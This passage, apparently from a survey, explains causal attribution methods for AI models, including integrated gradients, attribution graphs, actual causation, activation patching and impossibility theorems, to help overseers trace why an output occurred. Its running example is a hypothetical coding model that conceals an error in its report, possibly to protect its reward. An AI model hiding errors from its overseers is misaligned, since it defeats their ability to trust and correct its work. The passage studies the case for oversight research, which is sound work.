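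The amount of computation is another obstacle. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to try them all. Sampling a few orders helps, but each one still takes 10,000 runs of the network.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced integrated gradients because a plain gradient can be zero even when the input accounts for the whole output, as at x = 2 in the one-variable example. Researchers call this saturation. It is common in networks because, once there is plenty of evidence for a category, a little more or less hardly changes the score.

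The remedy is to measure the slope all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x:

contribution of x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope along the straight line between the two points. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of x's change from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 1/2 and the contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. Completeness holds here too, because the small changes along a path add up to the total change. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough to approximate the integral.

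For the concealed error, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with x1 and x2 both equal to α. In the OR version, the output is min(1, x1 + x2). Its slope with respect to x1 is 1 until α reaches 1/2, where the sum reaches 1, and 0 after that, so the average slope is 1/2. In the AND version, the output is x1 times x2, so its slope with respect to x1 is x2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 and also averages 1/2. The same holds for x2.

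Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must assign each of the two inputs a contribution of 1/2 in both versions. Completeness requires the contributions to add up to 1, and symmetry requires inputs that play interchangeable roles and have equal values to get equal credit.

The methods do differ on other functions. For min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credits x1 with the entire output of 1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the straight line between them. Shapley values give each input 1/2. The paper says it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

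"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" treats it as a defect that relevance propagation can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, since training might arrive at either network by chance. But someone who asks what produced an output may see this as a strength, because a method that ignores how a network reached its answer cannot distinguish the two. Integrated gradients also evaluates the network at blended inputs that never occurred, which puts it further from Salmon's ideal than a method that uses only the actual run.

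### Contributions inside a language model

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The model's structure makes logits easy to split into contributions from its components. Each attention head adds its result to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes one position in the text at a time, does the same. The logit for a token is the dot product of the final total with a list of weights for that token. Since the total is a sum, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Reading off these terms is called direct logit attribution.

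Suppose the logit for "complete" in a report is 6. One attention head might contribute 3.5, another 1.5, and all other components together 1. The model rescales the total just before the last step, which complicates this breakdown, so researchers treat the scaling factor from the actual run as a constant.

Direct logit attribution measures only each component's direct contribution to the output. An early component that detects the request for a short report may affect the output mainly through later components, so its direct contribution may be close to zero. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also traces indirect contributions. It uses equations that isolate the contribution of one part of a model to another, applies them recursively to all the components and discards those that contribute little. The paper presents this as a faster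 alternative to activation patching.

### Attribution graphs

The AI company Anthropic developed the most ambitious version of this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) graphs the steps a language model took to produce one token on one prompt. In the main example, the model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

Individual neurons make poor building blocks for such a graph, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to match the outputs of the model's MLPs while keeping few of its own units, called features, active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as being inside an acronym. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of the MLPs at that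 layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time, had 30 million features.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which on its own is a rough substitute for the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easiest predictions.

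A local replacement model is built to study a single prompt. It takes the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original model's run and holds them fixed. The attention patterns determine how much each position in the text draws on each other position. The local replacement model also adds back the difference between what the MLPs output and what the features reconstruct, so it matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

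The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate outputs and the added corrections, or error nodes. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of the source. The factor w(s→t) is the slope of the target's input with respect to the source, with everything non-linear held at its value from the actual run. This is the "slope × input" formula from Taylor decomposition, applied to one link in the chain. If a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the letter D is 0.5, the edge is 2. Because everything between the two features is now linear, the edges arriving at a feature add up to its total input.

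The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The researchers prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and causes a 20% drop in the share of behaviour the graph explains. In the acronym graph, three main paths remain. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and meet at a feature that promotes "DAG".

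Much is missing from such a graph. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so whatever passes through them is unexplained. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because it acts mainly through attention. The graph also leaves out inactive features, which brings back the problem with omissions. If the request for a short report worked by suppressing a feature that would otherwise have led the model to mention its error, that feature would not appear in the graph.

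A local replacement model can match the original model exactly on one prompt without working in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to an approximation that agrees with a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. To check it, they change the strength of features in the original model and see whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses were mostly in the predicted direction, with some deviations. This method for tracing what produced an output therefore relies on interventions to validate it, as the early work on relevance propagation relied on replacing patches of an image.

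Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for use on other companies' open models, and says the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. The software's download page, PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, lists both parts of the procedure, computing the graph and testing it by setting features to chosen values. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

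### What an overseer can do with contributions

An overseer who finds that a report concealed an error needs to explain that particular report. Rerunning the model produces other reports, which may not conceal the error. Contributions come from the run that took place, or from the exact text that the model read and wrote. They can also reveal things that nobody thought to test. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes a network that sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for. Integrated gradients showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design.

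Completeness lets the overseer check whether anything is missing from an explanation. In the concealed-error example, the output is 1 in both versions, and the contributions add up to 1. The effects of removing each reason separately don't allow this check, because they add up to 0 in the OR version and 2 in the AND version. Contributions can also be summed over groups, for instance to find how much of an image classifier's score came from the object and how much from the background. In an attribution graph, if error nodes supply half of a feature's input, the researcher knows that half of the explanation is missing.

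Redundant causes also get credit. In the OR version, either reason is enough to produce the output, so a test that removes one at a time rules out both. Giving each a share of one half keeps both as possible causes, but the shares don't show how many of them the developer has to address.

Hall doesn't think that production should guide decisions. He imagines a player who cares only that their team wins. The team will certainly win if the player stays on the bench and will probably lose if the player takes part. The player should obviously stay on the bench, even though they could help to produce a victory only by playing. Hall allows that production matters when people care about how an outcome comes about as well as whether it does, which is often true of oversight. A developer who wants future reports to mention errors needs to know what the reports depend on. But asking whether this model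 hid an error to protect its reward is, at least in part, asking what produced the report.

### The dependence on a baseline or rule

The standing objection to contributions is that they depend on the researcher's choice of baseline as well as on the network. Suppose the model and its report in the concealed-error example stay the same, but the developer always asks for short reports, so the natural baseline becomes x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. In the AND version, the output at this baseline is 0, and the threat to the model's reward now gets all the credit. In the OR version, the output at the baseline is already 1, so there is no difference to attribute and both reasons get zero.

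Relevance propagation needs a rule, and the two rules in the worked example gave x1 either 1 or 2 out of 9. Bach and colleagues count it as an advantage that the method needs no second point besides the input, but a rule can imply one. Montavon and colleagues show that, for a common type of network, the positive-weights rule amounts to a Taylor decomposition at every neuron, each with its own root point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and cites a proof that no such method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

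Defenders of contributions accept that there is a choice but deny that it is arbitrary. According to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, people who blame something on a cause always compare what happened with a situation in which the cause was absent, and the baseline only makes this comparison explicit. The paper recommends a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own, such as a black image for object recognition. An output near zero is not enough, because someone could slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that the network scores it zero for "elephant". With that picture as the baseline, the contributions would partly reflect the microscope. For relevance propagation, Montavon and colleagues suggest trying several rules and keeping the one whose top-ranked pixels lower the score fastest when removed. The 2026 survey recommends that researchers report their choices,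 and provides a ten-item checklist.

The reply works best where there is an obvious neutral case. A black image can reasonably stand in for "no object", but a coding session has no equivalent, since every session has some instructions and some consequences for honesty. The reply is also incompatible with Salmon's hope of doing without counterfactuals, because a baseline is an alternative to what happened. The two approaches are closer on this point than they may seem, since measuring counterfactual sensitivity also requires choosing an alternative.

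Even what counts as production in Hall's sense depends on how we describe the system. His last example is a unit that fires only if it receives signals from both c and d. If we describe it as a single unit, c and d together produce the firing. If we describe its smaller parts, the signal from c travels through them, while the signal from d only stops another part from blocking it, so d produces nothing. Hall concludes that either answer can be correct, depending on the level of description. Researchers who trace a language model's output face the same choice when they decide whether to describe the model in terms of neurons, features or whole attention heads.

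## The case for asking about necessity and sufficiency together

Neither approach described so far conveys everything in the four-row table for the concealed error. Removing one reason at a time skips the row where both are absent, and Shapley values are the same in the OR and AND versions.

Some researchers conclude that an explanation should state whether each factor is necessary and whether it is sufficient. A factor is necessary if the output would not have occurred without it, and sufficient if it brings about the output without the other factors. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) call necessity and sufficiency "the building blocks of all successful explanations".

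### Three readings of one function

Let N be the set of all factors present in the actual case. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be the output when an investigator keeps the factors in S and sets all the others to their baseline values. With two reasons, v has four values, one for each row of the table. An investigator can use v to score a factor i in three ways:

necessity of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

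sufficiency of i = v(i alone) − v(no factors)

Shapley value of i = average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all orders, where S contains the factors that come before i

Necessity takes i away from the complete set, as ablation does. Sufficiency adds i to the empty set. In the concealed-error example, both reasons get the same scores:

| | OR version | AND version |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
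| Sufficiency | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With only two factors, each one comes either first or last, so its Shapley value is the average of its sufficiency and its necessity. If one score is 0 and the other is 1, the average is 1/2 either way, so Shapley values can't distinguish the two versions. Reporting necessity and sufficiency separately preserves the difference.

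With more than two factors, the Shapley value also counts a factor's effect when only some of the others are present. In the three-feature example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, A3 has a Shapley value of 10 for the score. Its necessity is 20 and its sufficiency is 0, so A3 matters a great deal, but only in combination with other features.

Many methods draw the missing features at random from data instead of using one baseline. For a yes-or-no output, v(S) is then the probability of the output when the features in S keep their actual values. Watson and colleagues point out that this measures how close S comes to being sufficient, so a feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the sufficiency of other sets. They prefer to report which sets are sufficient.

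### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl combined necessity and sufficiency in their definition of the cause of a single past event. They describe the situation with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. Like Lewis, they ask whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, but they let the investigator hold other variables at chosen values.

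*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* sets out the original version, from 2001. It has three conditions:

1. The cause and the effect both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, changing the cause would undo the effect, and leaving the cause in place would preserve it. The effect must also survive if any of the variables outside that setting return to their actual values.
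3. No smaller set of facts meets the first two conditions.

In the OR version of the concealed error, the investigator can set x2 to 0. The output is then 1 if honesty would reduce the model's reward and 0 if it would not, so the threat to that reward is a cause. By the same reasoning, the request for short reports is also a cause.

Halpern's modified definition lets the investigator hold variables only at the values they actually had. In the OR version, x2 was 1, and while it stays at 1, changing x1 doesn't affect the output, so neither reason is a cause by itself. Changing both changes the output, so the two reasons together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". In the AND version, each reason is a cause under both the original and modified definitions, because removing it alone changes the output. Only the modified definition therefore distinguishes the two versions. Halpern sees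 merit in each result.

The definitions agree about Suzy and Billy, the rock-throwers in Hall's example. If the only variables are who throws and whether the bottle shatters, the case is identical to the OR version. Halpern and Pearl therefore add a variable for each rock, equal to 1 if that rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit. In the actual case, Suzy's rock hits and Billy's does not.

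Under the modified definition, the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock does not hit, and asks what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown. The bottle would have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever facts are held fixed, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws.

Hall used this case to argue that production is different from dependence, but here a test of dependence gives the answer he wanted. It does so only because the investigator knows from following the actual events which rock hit.

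### Degree of responsibility

Under these definitions, a factor is either a cause or not. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) adds a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the effect depended on the factor. The degree is 0 if the factor is not a cause.

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

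For the concealed error, each reason's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the OR version and 1 in the AND version. A degree of 1/2 means that one other thing has to change before removing this reason will help. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people assign responsibility. But the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election, so an overseer can't use completeness to check whether a cause is missing.

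Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out, but they define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one has live bullets, and none knows who. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This lets an overseer separate what the model's action caused from what could be expected from the information the model had.

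### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

AI systems run in many different circumstances, so researchers in machine learning often replace yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. Watson and colleagues discuss two that Pearl defined:

probability of necessity = the chance that removing the factor would prevent the output, in cases where both are present

probability of sufficiency = the chance that adding the factor would produce the output, in cases where both are absent

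Suppose the four combinations of the two reasons are equally common. In the OR version, the threat to reward and the concealment occur together in two combinations. Removing the threat ends the concealment in one of them, so the probability of necessity is 1/2. The threat and the concealment are both absent in one combination, and adding the threat there produces concealment, so the probability of sufficiency is 1. In the AND version, the probability of necessity is 1 and the probability of sufficiency is 1/2.

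These figures depend on both the model and its circumstances. If nearly every session included a request for short reports, the threat's probability of necessity in the OR version would fall almost to 0, even though the model was the same.

Watson and colleagues also use "necessity" to mean the share of cases with the output that also have the factor. By that measure, the threat to reward scores 2/3 in the OR version, because it is present in two of the three combinations that lead to concealment. Readers have to check which meaning a paper uses.

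The LENS algorithm looks for the smallest sets of features whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. In one test, a classifier wrongly rated the text "read book forget movie" as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for this rating, and that replacing any one of them with "plate" made the rating negative. This is the AND version with three factors. On 100 inputs from a German credit dataset, with a threshold of 0.9, an earlier method called Anchors fell short of the threshold for 14% of inputs and LENS for none. Much of this advantage comes from checking every subset of features, which is also the main drawback of LENS.

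In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the features that attribution methods rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They used LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs near one input, and SHAP. For 200 test inputs, they searched for altered inputs that would flip the prediction. To measure a feature's necessity, they let only that feature change and counted how often the search succeeded. To measure its sufficiency, they held the feature fixed, let all the others change, and recorded how far the success rate fell.

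On German credit data with 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many scores were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three flipped the prediction almost every time, so the sufficiency of the top features was close to zero.

Both tests are hard for a single feature to pass. The 17 lower-ranked features could all change together, and freezing one feature left 19 free. Higher-ranked features also tended to have higher necessity. A top rank is therefore poor evidence that a feature is necessary or sufficient, but the experiment doesn't show that the rankings are useless. Mothilal and colleagues recommend checking whichever property matters for the intended purpose.

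### Patching in both directions

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same pair of tests for components of a language model. Both tests use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Noising copies a component's value from the corrupted run into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it. Denoising copies the clean value into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

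If the behaviour requires both components A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If either component alone is enough, denoising identifies both, but noising one at a time misses them because the other still produces the behaviour. Backup components, which take over when another component fails, resemble this second case.

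Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron sufficient, because its clean value already reflects both words and the head's output. A component that is sufficient in this test may therefore be only the last step in the computation.

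Mueller recommends keeping a component if it passes either test. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends accepting an explanation of how a group of components produces a behaviour only if patching the group restores the behaviour, ablating the group destroys it, and the effect holds for new examples. The two recommendations are compatible. In the simple AND and OR cases, A passes only one of the tests, but A and B together pass both. An investigator can therefore keep components that pass either test during the search, then require the finished group to pass both.

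### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

The strongest evidence that the two questions concern one structure is a theorem about classifiers that researchers can write as exact logical rules. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction when only their values change. Each set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

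| | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| OR version | {x1}, {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| AND version | {x1, x2} | {x1}, {x2} |

By the theorem, a complete list of one kind of explanation is enough to work out the other. Fixing some feature values guarantees the prediction only if it blocks every way of changing that prediction. A sufficient reason must therefore include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sets that do so are exactly the sufficient reasons. The same holds with the two kinds swapped.

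Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read an item. It predicts "reads" if the item is short and either belongs to a new thread or has a known author. For an item with all three properties, {short, new thread} and {short, known author} are both sufficient reasons, and the contrastive explanations are {short} and {new thread, known author}. The paper lists only the first sufficient reason, but its own theorem shows that the list is incomplete. If the list were complete, changing the thread alone would change the prediction. The tree would still predict "reads", however, because the item would still be short and have a known author.

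*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation. Complete lists of both kinds of explanation therefore contain the same features, though they may combine them differently. This guarantee doesn't cover most practical methods, which give only one explanation or one score per feature.

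Contributions can be computed from the same lists. If v(S) is 1 when the values in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, the Shapley values for the item are 2/3 for its length and 1/6 each for the thread and the author. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) rejects Shapley values as a way of combining sufficient reasons, because the formula also uses sets that are not minimal. Willot (2026), in *Building a Bridge Between the Shapley Value, Prime Implicants and Counterfactual Explanations*, investigates when sufficient reasons and counterfactual explanations can supply v. The method tracks upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values while the list of explanations is growing. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, also choose a different v to correct misleading SHAP scores.

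### The number of combinations

A complete account of how n factors combine requires the value of v for all 2ⁿ subsets, each of which is a separate condition to test. Two factors give four conditions, ten give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. An overseer who runs a language model fifty times in each condition needs 51,200 runs for ten factors.

Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, prove that computing even highly simplified explanations of single predictions can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The task is easier for some simple models. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to compute every contrastive explanation for a decision tree in time that grows only polynomially with the tree's size.

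Watson and colleagues respond by reducing the number of factors, dividing emails into about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, instead of treating every word as a factor. They add that people couldn't use a very long explanation anyway. An overseer could likewise treat a paragraph of instructions as one factor, but might miss an important sentence inside it.

Another option is to measure only the necessity and sufficiency of each factor by itself. For ten factors this takes 22 conditions, including the ones with all factors and none. In the 11–0 election, however, taking one vote away from the winner leaves a 10–1 victory, and one vote alone loses 1–10. Each vote therefore has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 0, although together the eleven votes decided the election. Only tests on groups of intermediate size would reveal this. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which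 builds up a group by adding the most useful component at each step, but in this election the first steps would give no guidance.

In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) accept that groups of variables matter, since removing one of two redundant causes changes nothing. But because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of variables, they report a Shapley average for each variable, which again hides whether either cause alone is enough (OR) or both are needed (AND).

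### Which facts to hold fixed

Halpern and Pearl's approach also depends on which alternatives an investigator allows. Suppose that company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the original definition, B is not a cause if A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. If A could have dumped 30, B is a cause, because the fish would then have died with B's pollution and survived without it. The modified definition avoids this dependence by holding A at 100, so only A is a cause.

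Holding facts at their actual values can also mislead. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the investigator holds the poison fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of the victim's survival under all versions of the definition, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

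Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already argued that a theory of causation needs information about what is normal in addition to equations. An investigator can then exclude abnormal alternatives, such as the assassin adding poison when there is no antidote. This gives the expected answer for the coffee, but someone has to decide what counts as normal. For a coding agent whose users and instructions keep changing, that may be hard to settle.

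The choice of variables can change which factors count as causes. In the OR version of the concealed error, let b = 1 if the user asks for a short report and honesty would not reduce the reward. The rule that the model conceals the error if x1 = 1 or b = 1 gives the same output as the original rule in every row of the table. In the actual case, b is 0. If the investigator holds b at 0 and removes the threat to reward, the output changes to 0. With these variables, the threat is a cause and the request for a short report is not part of any cause.

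Halpern makes this point with the forest fire and considers it an advantage, since anyone who includes such a variable presumably cares how the outcome came about. But he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and judges definitions by whether they are useful. The table doesn't show whether b corresponds to a step the model really carries out, because that depends on the model's internal workings. An investigator who reports a cause should therefore also list the variables and the facts held fixed, so that the overseer can check whether another reasonable choice would change the verdict.

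## Can a contribution score predict what a change would do?

In the concealed-error example, an overseer who knows only the contributions can't predict whether dropping the request for short reports would make the model mention its error. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a large family of attribution methods has this problem with almost any flexible type of model.

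The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are linear. A method is linear if, whenever one model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. For SHAP, the proof applies to the version that fills in missing features without regard to the values of the other features. The proof also assumes that the inputs vary continuously, as income and pixel brightness do.

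Users have good reasons to like completeness. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks during surgery, points out that completeness puts the scores on roughly the same scale as the output. The paper also gives the common interpretation that a positive score means the feature generally increases the predicted risk. This could mean that the feature's actual value raised the output compared with the baseline, which is what a contribution measures. A doctor might also take it to mean that lowering the feature would lower the risk, which is the interpretation the theorem is about.

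### Guessing as the standard

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. The user applies some rule to the attribution scores, such as answering "yes" if income's attribution score is positive. The true-positive rate is how often the rule gives "yes" when the correct answer is yes, and the true-negative rate is how often it gives "no" when the correct answer is no. Both rates are guarantees that must hold for every model in the class.

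Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes at random 70% of the time has a true-positive rate of 0.7 and a true-negative rate of 0.3. For any such guesser, the two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the scores come from a complete and linear method, every rule satisfies

true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate.

No rule therefore has a better guarantee than guessing, however cleverly it combines the scores.

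### Why the theorem holds

For any set of contribution scores and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. For example, suppose a model has a single feature, with a baseline value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness fixes the feature's contribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does between 0 and 1 or just beyond 1. Each of the four models below consists of two straight lines, one from 0 to 0.5 and one from 0.5 onwards, which a small neural network can reproduce exactly.

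| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 (actual) | Output at 1.1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |

The feature has the same contribution score in models A, B and C, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's. Model D responds to the increase exactly as A does, but the feature's contribution score in D is negative. Changing a model's output at the baseline can produce any other score without affecting how the model responds to changes near 1.

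With several features, one can build such a function for each feature and add them up. SHAP and integrated gradients then score each feature from its own function alone, so all the scores and all the local responses can be chosen separately. In SHAP, the baseline output is usually an average over the data. One can change that average by altering only the outputs for values far from the input, which leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged.

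To prove the inequality, suppose the user's rule answers yes with probability p when it receives a particular set of scores. Two models share those scores, but the correct answer is yes for one and no for the other. The rule's guaranteed true-positive rate is therefore at most p and its guaranteed true-negative rate is at most 1 − p, so the two rates add up to at most 1.

### Very small changes and smoother models

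Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. At the actual value of 1, the slopes of the four models are 1, 0, −1 and 1, which correctly describe how each output responds to a very small change. Bilodeau and colleagues show with this contrast that a simple local method can succeed at a task where a complete and linear one fails.

Even for a polynomial, a contribution can have the opposite sign to the effect of a small change. Polynomials have no sharp bends, and a single formula determines their behaviour both near the input and far from it, so the mismatch does not require a model with sharp bends. For example, the function 3x − 2x² is 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the contribution of x is 1. The slope is 3 − 4x, which is −1 at x = 1, so raising x a little would lower the output.

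### Tests on trained networks

The theorem guarantees that unfavourable models exist, but networks trained on real data might not be among them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the attribution methods on networks of this kind.

One task was recourse, which means working out how changing a feature would affect a prediction, such as how a change in income would affect a borrower's predicted probability of default. The other was detecting spurious features, such as a watermark that an image classifier relies on instead of the object in the picture. The researchers plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, so random guessing appears as a diagonal line.

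Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the impossibility result applies to neural networks on real data, where SHAP and integrated gradients may be no better than random guessing. The guarantee for gradients doesn't carry over to these tasks, because getting an applicant a different decision and removing a watermark in a test both require a change of some size.

### Near-zero scores in clinical trials

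Bilodeau and colleagues also give a practical example of the misreading from medicine. Clinical trials have eligibility criteria, such as limits on age or laboratory results, and strict criteria make it hard to find enough patients. In 2021, Liu and colleagues presented Trial Pathfinder, a tool that simulates lung cancer trials under different criteria. It used the records of 61,094 patients, according to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022* (2022). For each combination of criteria, it estimates the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate under the treatment with that under the alternative. It then gives each criterion a Shapley value for its effect on that ratio.

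Users of the tool take a Shapley value near zero to mean that a criterion has no real effect, which makes it a candidate for removal. But a Shapley value is an average, and effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.70 with either of two criteria alone, and 0.80 with both. Adding either criterion lowers the ratio by 0.10 if it is added first and raises it by 0.10 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. But removing it from the full set would change the ratio from 0.80 to 0.70. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so the theorem's assumption of continuous inputs doesn't hold here, but treating a value near zero as evidence of no effect is the same mistake.

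This interpretation is still in use. In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version of the tool to trials of the drug dupilumab for asthma and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They write that a value close to 0 suggests a criterion "does not have a significant effect". *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, which covers nine trials for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, interprets values near 0 the same way.

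Both studies also removed the selected criteria and estimated the treatment effect again. The myeloma study removed an average of two criteria per trial, which changed the hazard ratio by an average of 0.12 in one database and 0.20 in the other. The COPD study cut the criteria from 29 to 9, which raised the number of patients from 4,333 to 118,739. It measured the effect as the rate of flare-ups on the drug divided by the rate without it. Makgoeng and colleagues report that the estimates changed by less than 10%, but their results give a ratio of 0.51 with all the criteria and 0.35 with the reduced set. The 0.51 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.79. Even so, these repeated estimates are more reliable evidence of what removing the criteria does than the Shapley values are.

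*Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports a similar recalculation for the original lung cancer trials. Relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. So Liu and colleagues' recommendation may be sound even if the reasoning from individual scores is not.

### What a user knows about the model

Defenders of contribution scores can fairly reply that the scores were not designed to predict the effect of changes. The theorem doesn't show that any contribution is wrong. In models A, B and C, the output is 1 higher than at the baseline, and the feature accounts for all of the difference. But people who use the scores to decide what to change can still be misled.

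Another reply is that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the model. In a weighted sum, each contribution is the slope multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, so a user who knows the model has this form can divide by that distance to get the slope. In the earlier example of 3x1 + x2, dividing the contributions 3 and 2 by the input values 1 and 2 gives the slopes 3 and 1.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, investigated how much a user has to know for an explanation to be informative. They start with all the models that the user considers possible and that give the observed output. The explanation then rules out some of these models. They call the explanation informative if, on some sample of other inputs, the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of outputs than the full set could. An explanation that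 leaves every combination possible gives the user no information about the model's other predictions.

By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Such a tree can isolate any finite number of points in tiny regions, and its outputs elsewhere can then be chosen to produce any SHAP scores. The same holds for a sum of trees that each use one feature, even though SHAP recovers each tree's contribution exactly. If the depth is limited to K, the tree has at most 2^K different outputs and SHAP becomes informative.

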